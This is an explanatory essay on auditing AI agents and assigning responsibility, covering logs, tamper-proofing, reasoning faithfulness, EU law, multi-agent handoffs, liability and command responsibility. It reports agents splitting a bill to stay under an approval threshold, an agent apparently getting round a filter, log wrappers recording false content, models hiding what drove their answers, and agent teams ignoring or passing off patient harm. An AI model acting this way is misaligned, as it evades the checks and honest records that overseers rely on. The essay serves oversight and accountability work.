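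Zhao, who also worked on *Auditable Agents*, has a more illuminating argument. Imagine two versions of March that leave the same log. In one, every email was harmless, and in the other, one email contained prices. A method that reads only the log has to give both versions the same verdict. Either verdict, "complied" or "broke the rule", would be wrong about one version, so a method that never makes a false finding can't give either. Logging a million more emails in the same format would not rule out either version.

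The company should start with its rules, list the facts needed to check each one, and look for those facts in a real log entry. This works only for rules that a machine could check. A rule against tactless emails, for example, requires judgement however much the company records.

A missing log entry does not prove that the event didn't happen. In Zhao's example, a firm loses an hour of approval records while moving them to new storage. An email sent during that hour has no surviving approval record, but Zhao does not count it as a breach, because somebody may have approved it. Losing the records is a separate failing, probably by a different person. For the same reason, a log should be able to record that there were no retries. Without that entry, a reader can't tell whether the agent succeeded on the first try or the system didn't count retries.

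### Protecting the log from tampering

If Priya could edit the log, she could delete the record that she opened the alert. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such edits on a four-level scale.

| Level | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing exposes an edit | Anyone with access can change the record silently |
| Append-only | The system refuses to delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link exposes a change inside an entry |
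| Hash-chained | Each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one | Someone who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain |
| Signed | A secret key signs the entries, so outsiders can verify them | Whoever holds the key can sign something false |

Each entry in a hash chain stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry creates a mismatch with the next. To hide the change, a forger has to rebuild every later entry. The company can make this rebuilding detectable by giving the latest fingerprint to an outside firm every night. The company has to start doing this before anything goes wrong, because signing a log after an incident doesn't show whether someone had already changed it.

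These protections cover only what the software wrote, which may be false. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made its wrapper keep false records. In 14 runs the wrapper left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model hadn't produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the wrapper refused them and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. This problem and a similar one left tool calls out of the logs of 19 of its 28 runs in one set of tests, though each log looked complete. This is the same kind of gap as the missing record of the blocked email.

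Careful reading doesn't help much in spotting altered logs. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and people to identify the altered ones. The best AI model flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

A second record that the wrapper could not write to made it possible to detect altered logs. It captured the traffic between the wrapper and the model, the processes that ran and the files that changed. In the strictest test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, comparing this record with the wrapper's log caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched logs. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes each and involved only coding agents, so a long-running purchasing agent might be harder to check.

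The pump company probably has some second records already, since its mail server logs outgoing emails and its bank logs payments. Zhao gives an example in which an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail server lists four. The agent might have sent the fourth, or a person using the same account might have, and the signature can't be used to tell which.

Approvals need a second record too. In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's chat window records that a user confirmed an email, but the login server, which issues the formal approvals that company policy requires, has no approval for it. If the server's records are complete, the email broke the policy, though the user may still have agreed to it. And if the only record of Wei's click came from the agent's own wrapper, it would be weak evidence against him.

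### Measurements of gaps, speed and recovery

Nian and colleagues support their framework with three sets of measurements, all made with their own tools.

A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, of which the scanner rated 269 critical. About 64% involved tools that accept unchecked input from the model. These are security weaknesses rather than gaps in logs, though a project that doesn't check what its tools receive is perhaps unlikely to keep careful records of it. The count may include many false alarms. A later version of the scanner reported 680 problems in another agent platform, and an automatic review marked 615 of those as probable false alarms, mostly because the platform deliberately trusts its plug-ins.

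The second set tested a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record of it. The program stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 ordinary calls. It added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical call and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99% of calls. A model usually takes between one and thirty seconds to reply, so nobody would notice the delay. A company would therefore struggle to argue that good records would make its agents too slow, although these measurements don't cover storage or the time people spend deciding what to record.

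One method can help an investigator work out which agent wrote what when the logs are gone. It hides a statistical pattern in each agent's wording, which someone with the right key can detect later. In tests with four to six agents, it matched 82 to 87% of the text to the agent that wrote it. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the match rate was 21 to 25%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

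That is far too low to justify blaming anyone. The method also works only if somebody switched it on before the incident, and it identifies the agent that wrote a passage, not the person who authorised a payment. The authors accept that it can't replace a log, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system, from first record to verdict.

### Whether an agent can explain itself

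Many models write out their reasoning before they act. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies increasingly use this reasoning as an audit log, and warns that these audits are unsound if the reasoning does not reflect what the model computed.

A model's written reasoning often doesn't show what produced its answer. In some experiments, researchers put a hint to the answer in a question and check whether the model mentions relying on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hint they had relied on less than 20% of the time. Models trained to reason are more faithful than others, but still far from fully so. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) examines cases in which the model has settled on its answer before the written reasoning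 begins, so the reasoning can't have produced it.

Training may make this worse. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) argues that models become good at giving reasons that sound good and safe to human judges because developers reward them for doing so.

Stated reasoning still has some value as evidence despite these findings. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes evidence that models depend more on their reasoning when problems need more computation, and *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that faithfulness depends on the model and the task. An agent working through a forty-step purchase may depend on its notes in a way that a model answering a quiz question does not. The 20% figure comes from tests of 2025 models with planted hints, so it isn't a reliable estimate for today's purchasing agents. But *Lie to Me* also describes models that seem faithful while leaving out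 a key factor, and an investigator reading a single log can't easily see what is missing.

An explanation requested afterwards, like the "confession" in the PocketOS case, is even weaker evidence. The model writes a new text from whatever record is available, and the wording of the question may influence the answer. If Ines asks the agent why it ignored the filter, it will probably accept that premise and apologise fluently.

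*Position* (2026) describes testing a model's stated reason by changing the factor it called decisive and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose the agent says it converted the spreadsheet because Halden can open only PDFs. An engineer could rerun the task twenty times in a copy of the system that can't send real email, with a note saying that Halden prefers spreadsheets. If the agent still converts the file eighteen times, its stated reason was probably not the real one. If it stops converting when the engineer turns the filter off, it was probably getting round the filter. The engineer can run this test only if the log kept the original request, instructions, documents and software versions, and the developer still offers that version of the model.

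Stored reasoning is also good evidence of whether someone had notice of a problem. If the agent wrote "the filter will not read a PDF" and Priya's screen displayed that sentence, she had notice, even if the sentence had nothing to do with why the agent acted.

A log should mark which parts are the agent's own words and which are results from tools or other systems. Dai and colleagues asked AI readers what share of the evidence they cited rested on something besides the agent's own account. The readers overestimated that share by 18 to 55 percentage points. The study didn't test people on this question, but a busy manager could easily make the same mistake.

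### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates logs for high-risk systems but specifies little about what they must contain. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring.

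The article lists minimum contents only for the logs of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. For an agent that screens job applicants, the article doesn't mention blocked attempts or what the approver saw. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging was at the final draft stage in September 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval.

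Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the rule for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the rule for deployers. A deployer that rents an agent running on the developer's computers may control almost none of the logs, so the contract should specify which logs the deployer can obtain and how quickly.

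The legal minimum of six months is a short time to keep logs of payments. If the company pays a forged bill in January and deletes the log in July, the log will be gone when the annual audit finds the forgery thirteen months after the payment. It would make more sense to keep records for as long as it might take to discover the harm.

The law that postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028 didn't change the wording of the three articles. But under the European Union's amended rules, most systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The pump company's purchasing agent isn't high-risk, so these duties don't apply to it and the company can choose how much detail to log.

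### The case against logging everything

A company has good reasons not to record everything its agents do, even though the full log of the email seems much better than the thin one.

Privacy is one reason not to log everything. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can contain the whole task, the agent's reasoning, any personal data it retrieved and details of its login tokens, which makes it a valuable target. A thief who steals the full log and its attachments gets the same price list that Halden got, along with every other file the agent has sent. Companies are also expected under data protection law to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, blacking out sensitive parts and storing fingerprints of documents instead of the documents themselves, but concede that they haven't shown which of these methods leave enough evidence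 for an audit.

If the company keeps only the fingerprint of the PDF, it can't prove which file left until somebody produces a copy, and without a copy it can't determine what the file contained. One compromise is to encrypt the files, store them apart from the log for a fixed period, and require two people to agree before anyone opens them.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for most office agents. The second record in the study by Dai and colleagues needed 1.08 times the space of the logs it was used to check, and took up 2.78 times as much in practice because two of the wrappers kept rewriting their files. That is little for a firm that sends a few hundred emails a day, but could be a lot for one whose coding agents run all night. Staff time probably costs more, since someone has to define each field, keep it accurate when the software changes and respond to the alerts.

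Detailed logs also make it easy to watch staff. If the log records when Wei's screen opened and when he clicked, a manager can work out that he takes ninety seconds over each approval and that a colleague takes ten. The manager may then ask Wei to speed up, so a log meant to show whether he had enough time would leave him with less. The AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system at work, but that doesn't prevent managers from using the log this way. A company could promise in writing to use approval times only in inquiries and in planning workloads, and could record each time anyone, including a manager, looks at them.

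Finally, more logging can make blame less fair. Clerks and approvers work in software that automatically records their clicks, while senior people make many of their decisions in meetings and phone calls. If the company makes its software logs more detailed, it will learn more about what Wei did, but nothing more about the meeting where Ines decided to stop checking PDFs.

This is a reason to log different things, not only to log less. The company could block any change to a filter or a permission until the engineer records who asked for it and why. It could also record who received each warning, and keep requests for more staff or narrower permissions along with the answers. These entries are few, cost little to keep, and contain little personal data. To check the balance, a reviewer can identify the most senior person who could be named in each kind of entry. If that person is always an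 approver, the log leaves out the decisions of anyone more senior.

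## Keeping the responsibility chain through handoffs

The purchasing agent has worked alone so far, but many companies divide the work among several agents. A person gives a task to a coordinating agent, which plans it and passes parts to worker agents. The workers then call tools or send requests to agents at other firms. Even a log that records all of this can be hard to use, because each handoff is a new message that may omit something from the previous one.

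Surapani and colleagues point out that the responsibility chain often branches and merges because tasks do. One payment may depend on results from three workers, each with different instructions.

### How "pay if verified" becomes "pay"

Suppose the pump company's purchasing agent now coordinates an accounts agent that checks bills and a payment agent that pays them. Nadia asks the purchasing agent to deal with a $7,400 bill from Marlow Seals, an existing supplier. The amount is below $10,000, so nobody has to approve the payment.

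| Handoff | Message | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia to the purchasing agent | "Pay Marlow's $7,400 bill if the warehouse has verified the delivery. I think we sent some of the seals back." | Nothing yet |
| Purchasing agent to the accounts agent | "Marlow Seals, $7,400. Pay if verified." | Nadia's name, her doubt, and who has to verify what |
| Accounts agent to the payment agent | "Marlow bill is fine. Pay $7,400." | The condition |

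The payment agent then sends the bank a payee and an amount, but not the reason for the payment. It also tells Marlow's agent that the money is on its way, so Marlow marks the bill as settled, although Nadia suspected part of the bill was wrong.

Each message looks reasonable by itself. The accounts agent checked the bill, but only against the order, which can't show whether the seals arrived or went back. "Verified" became ambiguous when the purchasing agent left out the warehouse. Nadia appears in the payment log, as `payment-agent FOR nadia PAY 7400`, as the person behind a payment she had told the agent not to make until somebody checked the delivery.

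Dividing a task can also bypass a limit even when every agent obeys it. If a coordinating agent splits a $48,000 bill into five instalments of $9,600, each payment is under the $10,000 approval threshold, so no approver sees any of them.

Besanson names three such failures: constraint laundering (a limit disappears between agents), authority escalation (a worker can do more than the person who gave the task) and attribution dilution (it becomes unclear who was behind an action). The Marlow payment involves constraint laundering and attribution dilution. It would also involve authority escalation if the payment agent could pay suppliers that Nadia isn't allowed to pay.

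This happens partly because agents usually comply with any request that their safety training doesn't rule out, so in a long chain each one can become "an unthinking router". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, compares this with what management theorists call a zone of indifference, the range of orders that an employee follows without thinking about them. The paper recommends that agents question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. Here, the accounts agent should have asked who was supposed to verify what. The purchasing agent still had Nadia's message and could have answered without disturbing her.

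### A record that travels with the task

A company can prevent many of these losses by keeping the important facts outside the messages, in a record that accompanies the task and that no agent can rewrite. For the Marlow bill, it might look like this when it reaches the payment agent:

```
asked_by:    nadia
request:     "Pay Marlow's $7,400 bill if the warehouse has
              verified the delivery. I think we sent some of
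              the seals back."
planned_by:  purchasing-agent
checked_by:  accounts-agent (bill matches order)
acting:      payment-agent
authority:   nadia: one payment, Marlow Seals, up to $7,400
rules:       existing suppliers only; approval above $10,000
condition:   warehouse confirms delivery        OPEN
doubt:       possible returned goods (nadia)
```

The condition has its own field, which a checking program can read before it lets the payment tool run. While the condition is open, the program refuses the payment, whatever the accounts agent wrote. Only the warehouse's account can close the condition. If the accounts agent could close it too, it would probably do so after comparing the bill with the order, and the record would contain the same mistake as the message.

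The purchasing agent would probably have to turn Nadia's sentence into a condition. It could get this wrong, so it should show her the last two lines before it starts. She can read them in a few seconds, and only she knows what she meant.

Besanson proposes similar protections. A worker inherits the limits of whoever gave it the task. If several parties stand behind an action, the agent may do only what they are all allowed to do. The log forms a tree with a branch for each part of the task, so an investigator can follow any action back to the original request.

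Tomašev and colleagues also want permissions to shrink at each handoff. The payment agent needs authority for one payment to Marlow, not the purchasing agent's authority to pay every supplier. A login token can carry a limit like this, but it has no standard field for recording Nadia's doubt.

Surapani and colleagues propose keeping two separate records, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of information came from. Suppose Marlow's bill contained the words "delivery verified by warehouse" and the accounts agent believed them. The record of authority would show no problem, running from Nadia through the purchasing agent to the two workers. Only the record of information would show that the verification came from Marlow, the company requesting payment.

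A travelling record is harder to maintain outside the company. Suppose the pump company's agent books a delivery with a freight firm's agent, which passes the job to a haulier's agent. The pump company has no contract with the haulier, and the freight firm may not want to reveal whom it uses. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the freight agent monitor the haulier's agent and send the pump company a signed report on its work. The pump company would then rely on the freight firm's ability to monitor others, which an independent body could certify.

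A signed report can still be false, and it can lose information just as a message can. One of the paper's examples gives a subtask a quality score of 0.87, and a reader can't tell from that number what went wrong. The contract could require the freight firm to keep its full records and hand them over after an incident. The pump company may not want outsiders to read Nadia's suspicions about a supplier, so it could send only the conditions and a reference number and keep her words in its own records.

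### Accepting liability or stopping to ask

Even with a perfect record, Nadia can't be expected to check an agent four handoffs away that she has never heard of. Tomašev and colleagues' answer is what they call a liability firebreak, a point in the chain that the contract fixes beforehand. An agent that reaches it must do one of two things:

- take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user against the other agents' failures
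- stop and ask the person for fresh authority

At a firebreak, the freight firm's agent would either guarantee the delivery, whichever haulier it picked, or ask the pump company whether the haulier was acceptable. It could not pass the job to a haulier and later blame the haulier. The paper applies the same principle to ordinary handoffs. Agents "cannot absolve themselves of accountability by blaming subcontractors", so the pump company claims from the freight firm, which claims from the haulier.

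The advantage is that the party picking the next link has to decide who bears the risk before anything goes wrong. That party can also most easily find out whether the link is reliable.

Agents that stop to ask can send too many requests. If Nadia gives them forty bills and each involves three handoffs, a firebreak at every handoff could mean 120 requests. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want more friction where a task is critical or uncertain, and stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. The pump company could sensibly place firebreaks just before a payment and wherever a task leaves the firm. If a request before the Marlow payment had shown Nadia her original words beside the proposed action, she would probably have noticed that the condition was missing.

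### Who pays when software "assumes liability"

An agent has no money of its own, so a person or firm has to back any liability it takes on. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that whoever accepts a task should first put a sum in escrow, where a third party holds it until the task is finished. The customer has a fixed period to dispute the result. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money.

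The sum may be far too small. If the operator of a payment agent had put up $5,000, the forged $48,000 bill would still have cost the pump company $43,000. The dispute period may also be too short. The company discovered the fraud after three weeks, so a one-week period would already have ended. Under the proposal, a late discovery still lowers the agent's reputation score, which might protect later customers but wouldn't repay the company.

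Passing claims along a chain of contracts works only if every firm in the chain can pay. If the haulier goes bankrupt, the freight firm bears the loss. If the freight firm goes bankrupt, the pump company may bear the loss even though the haulier was at fault and could pay, because the pump company has no contract with the haulier.

Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, reach a similar conclusion from American law. Ordinarily, a principal delegates a task to an agent, and both must consent to the relationship. Gabison and Xian argue that today's AI agents can't give real consent. The principal can still face a claim for choosing an agent carelessly or failing to supervise it. When an AI agent picks other AI agents for parts of the task, they think the claim is more likely to be for negligent supervision. A deployer therefore can't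 count on escaping liability just because its software, rather than an employee, picked the subcontractor.

They want developers and users to divide the liability by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable when there is no contract. Developers may resist an open-ended promise because they can't foresee how customers will use their agents. A developer is therefore unlikely to sell an agent cheaply and also accept full liability for everything downstream.

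How well a firebreak works therefore depends on the firm or insurer that the contract names. Like other contract terms, it determines who pays but doesn't establish who did wrong.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

If no record was passed along with the task, an investigator has to find the mistake by reading what the agents wrote to each other. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether AI could do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent responsible and the step where it made the decisive error. The best of three methods picked the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. Reasoning models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were not good enough for practical use either.

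These results are out of date, because the models are much older than today's and the methods were a first attempt. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists two further benchmarks from 2026 and a series of newer methods, including one that turns a flat log into a graph of causes. *ASCon* (2026) proposes a model that analyzes agents and steps in the context of each other, and cites a competing method that narrows down the relevant part of the log before looking for the error. The earlier success rate of finding the right step one time in seven is therefore not a reliable estimate for current tools.

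Even with better accuracy, it would still be arguable which step in the Marlow chain was the decisive error. The purchasing agent left out the warehouse, which made the accounts agent's mistake likely, but the accounts agent could still have asked. A dataset with one correct answer per failure can count only one of these errors as decisive. One of the newer benchmarks is subtitled "A multi-perspective benchmark and evaluation", so other researchers also seem to have doubted that a single answer is enough.

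Finding the faulty agent also doesn't identify a responsible person. An engineer may have told the purchasing agent to keep its messages under ten words to save money. The "faulty" agent then followed its instructions, and the engineer is the person to ask. An automatic tool helps a manager decide where to read first, but the manager shouldn't use its output as a finding against anyone.

### Why teams of agents checked less

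Handoffs can also cause harm when no information is lost, because each agent may leave the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. It tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, usually with about thirty runs of each arrangement.

In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and staying within budget.

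The single agent did the whole job. In the team, a project manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coding agents could not message each other. With the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases that the team's programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Among 28 patients with sepsis, that is 16 or 17 more missed cases. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

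An AI model read the transcripts to see what had happened. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than the single agent to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing patients, or to try to fix the problem after discovering it. Some agents ignored the harm, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and first studied it in bystanders at emergencies.

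The problem was that no agent's instructions included checking the whole program. Each agent followed its instructions for one part, and an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also do damage.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. In one version, the project manager made one of the eight coding agents the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In another, the project manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows each arrangement's average improvement over the ordinary team across the models. The last column shows how much of that improvement remains after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it.

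| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Gain left after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

Most of the safety lead's benefit seems to come from more testing, discovery and fixing. The document hardly changed those, so the researchers infer that the document made the agents more cautious about their own parts. The lead alone worked well on three models and unevenly on the other two, while the lead and the document together worked on all five.

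Telling all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole did not reliably close the gap. Neither did requiring them to report concerns to the project manager or having them review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. These results fit the case for naming one person in an allocation table and giving that person the authority to act.

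The other experiments support this less strongly. In a news-recommendation task, teams recommended more misinformation than single agents, but the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models. Together, the lead and the document closed most of the gap. Differences in testing and fixing consistently explained part of the gap on only one model. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from harmless to clearly unethical. On one older model, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher for ethics than the single agent.

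All the models were Claude models, and two of the four authors work at Anthropic. The AI that read the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, although it had to quote evidence for its judgements. The adjustment shows that the missing checks were associated with worse results, but doesn't prove that they caused them. The large effect of naming a lead, however, came from a direct experimental comparison, and the practice is easy to copy.

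As with a checking program, a person still has to answer for what the safety lead does, most naturally whoever decided how to divide the work. A deployer who knows about results like these and still builds a team in which nobody checks the combined work would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

### Lacey v. State Farm

Lawyers at two firms made much the same mistake in April 2025, when false citations from AI tools passed between them and into a court document. The sanctions order from the federal district court for central California (C.D. Cal., 2025) includes sworn statements from three of the lawyers, so readers can follow each handoff.

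Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over a claim. Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented her. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over documents, asked both sides for short briefs.

A partner at Ellis George, busy preparing for another trial, used three AI tools to research an outline. He emailed it to K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. An associate there wrote most of the brief. He checked the cases he had found himself but not the ones in the outline, because he believed someone had already checked those. A K&L Gates partner read the draft and "presumed, but did not specifically confirm" that someone would check it before filing. The Ellis George partner assumed this had been done, and his firm filed the brief.

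About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner noticed two problems and emailed the lawyers. About two hours later they submitted a new version that corrected those two but still contained about half a dozen other AI errors. Their email said that the two citations had been "inadvertently included" and didn't mention AI. Wilner learned that they had used AI only after he ordered them to explain themselves under oath.

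The case involves several roles that are easy to confuse:

| Role | Who had it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced the error | The Ellis George partner | That AI had produced some of the research |
| Passed it on | The K&L Gates associate | Only that a trusted colleague had sent it |
| Had a duty to check | Lawyers at both firms | That the brief was going to a court |
| Failed to act on a warning | Both firms | That at least two citations were false |

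K&L Gates argued that it deserved no sanction because its lawyers had not known about the AI, had no reason to doubt their colleagues, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner disagreed, writing that although sending the outline without disclosing its origin had put the firm's lawyers at risk, they should have checked it. He suggested that the second submission was the worst failure, which seems right. Trusting a respected colleague partly excuses the associate for the first version, but after Wilner's email everyone had notice that the research was unreliable.

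Wilner found that the lawyers' conduct as a group was "tantamount to bad faith". He threw out the briefs, refused the documents Lacey's side had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his fees and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the whole amount from either of them, and Wilner did not have to decide their shares.

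He did not penalize any individual lawyer, though he did not clear them of wrongdoing either. He called the affair a "collective debacle", accepted their apologies as sincere and thought that punishing them further would serve no purpose. Lacey was not at fault and paid none of the money, but she lost the motion because of what her lawyers did.

K&L Gates already blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without special training, and none of those working on the brief had access. This rule might have prevented the problem, but it didn't cover material sent by another firm. Besanson's term "constraint laundering" fits this well, although nobody here was trying to evade the rule. A line at the top of the outline stating which parts came from AI would have let the rule work as intended. Ellis George told Wilner that its partner had described the notes as "not intended to be a guide", but that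 warning was too vague for a colleague to know what to check.

Wilner could reconstruct the chain because the people in it remembered what they had assumed and admitted it under oath, which agents can't do. In the Marlow chain, software introduced the error and passed it on, so an investigator has to ask who configured the purchasing agent's messages and who let the payment agent act without seeing the original request. The duty to check belonged to whoever should have put a check before the payment. If the company never gave anyone that job, the investigator should ask Ines, who owns the agent.

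## Judging a supervisor when nobody approved the act

Nobody approved the $7,400 payment to Marlow Seals, because it was under the $10,000 limit. If the money is lost, colleagues may blame Priya, who watches the purchasing agent and can pause it. She didn't order the payment, so if she did anything wrong, it was leaving the agent running.

Military law has dealt with faults of this kind for eighty years. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior can be guilty if subordinates committed atrocities and the superior failed to prevent or punish them, even if the superior neither ordered nor wanted the crimes.

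Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, take three main elements from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC):

- Control: the superior had effective control over the people who committed the crimes.
- Knowledge: the superior knew, or should have known, that they were about to commit crimes or had done so.
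- Measures: the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

Effective control means a real ability to prevent or punish. Formal rank creates only a presumption of control, which evidence can rebut. Priya's name in the "can stop it" column would create a similar presumption, and an investigator would still have to find out whether she could stop the agent in practice.

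### How much a commander has to know

The case that made the doctrine famous left the knowledge requirement unclear. General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japan's army in the Philippines from October 1944. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila, while American attacks disrupted his communications. He said he had neither ordered the killings nor known about them. In December 1945, an American military commission found that he had failed to control his troops and sentenced him to death, without clearly finding that he knew what they were doing. The US Supreme Court let the verdict stand. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that American forces were punishing Yamashita for lacking control of his army after doing everything they could to destroy that control.

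Later courts required more proof. In 1948, American judges trying German generals at Nuremberg held that to establish guilt, the prosecution had to show personal neglect, not just a place in the chain of command.

The most careful treatment of knowledge comes from the case of Tihomir Blaškić. He commanded Croatian Defence Council forces during events in Bosnia's Lašva Valley between 1992 and 1994, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Tihomir Blaškić*. The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, convicted him at trial of ordering crimes and of failing as a commander to prevent or punish them, and sentenced him to 45 years in prison. In 2004, the tribunal's appeal judges overturned most of the convictions and cut the sentence to nine years.

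The ICTY appeal judgment corrects the trial judges' standard of knowledge for both ordering a crime and command responsibility. A person who gives an order must be aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will be committed in carrying it out. Knowledge of "any kind of risk, however low" is not enough, because every military order carries some risk that a soldier will commit a crime. For command responsibility, the superior must have had information that would have put him on notice of his subordinates' crimes. The judges rejected negligence as a basis for guilt, so a commander who merely neglected to find out would not be guilty under this rule.

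These two rulings are easy to confuse. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) quotes the "any kind of risk" phrase as part of the command rule, but the judges wrote it about ordering. At the pump company, the ordering rule is the better comparison for Nadia, who gives the agent its tasks, and the command rule is the better one for Priya.

Everyone who supervises an agent knows that it will sometimes make mistakes, but by analogy with the Blaškić appeal, this general knowledge is not notice. Notice doesn't require information about a particular crime, though. In a judgment on the Rwandan general Augustin Bizimungu, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, the test was whether the superior had information "sufficiently alarming" to suggest that similar crimes might follow and to justify further inquiry. Three unfamiliar names in a list of suppliers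 would probably not be alarming enough, but they probably would be if all three had bank accounts opened that month.

Article 28 is stricter for military commanders, because it covers those who "should have known". In 2009, at an early stage of the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, ICC judges explained that this gives commanders a duty to find out what their troops are doing, even without a warning. The trial judges did not test this reading, because they found that Bemba actually knew what his troops were doing.

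Article 28 is more lenient toward civilian superiors. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro 2023) notes that, to be held responsible, they must have known of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them. Priya is a civilian, so this more lenient rule is the part of Article 28 closest to her case.

### The Bemba acquittal

Bemba led the MLC, a Congolese rebel movement whose soldiers entered the Central African Republic in October 2002 to support its president. They murdered, raped and looted there until March 2003. In 2016, three trial judges unanimously convicted Bemba as the soldiers' commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018, the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two.

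According to the ICC's announcement, the majority found that the trial judges had made two errors. They had convicted Bemba for specific acts outside the charges, and they had wrongly assessed whether he took all necessary and reasonable measures. He was acquitted because of the second error. The first alone would not have cleared him, because one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging were still within the charges (ICC Appeals Chamber, 2018).

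In the first days of the operation, Bemba's movement set up an inquiry, which led to a case file against a lieutenant and other soldiers accused of pillaging. The trial judges thought his measures were too limited in mandate, execution or results. The majority replied that nobody can fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution" (quoted in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice*, 2018). A commander who sets up an independent inquiry has to let it work without interfering.

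Buchan and Tsagourias read the judgment to mean that shortcomings count against the commander if they were serious, he knew about them, and he had both the authority and the practical ability to correct them. The judges should also allow for his distance from the events.

Suppose Priya pauses the purchasing agent after a false payment, asks an engineer for a fix, and restarts the agent once the engineer reports that it works. If the fix fails, it would be unfair to blame her for that alone. Blaming her would be fairer if she had seen bad test results.

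The acquittal remains contested. A commentary in International Justice Monitor (2018) describes harsh criticism of it, including from within the appeal panel. Amnesty International's *Bemba Judgment warrants better investigations and fair trials* challenged several of the critics' points. If one more judge had voted against acquittal, the lesson for supervisors would have been harsher.

### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

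Command responsibility was made for people who command other people. Lawyers disagree about whether it can cover a person who commands a machine.

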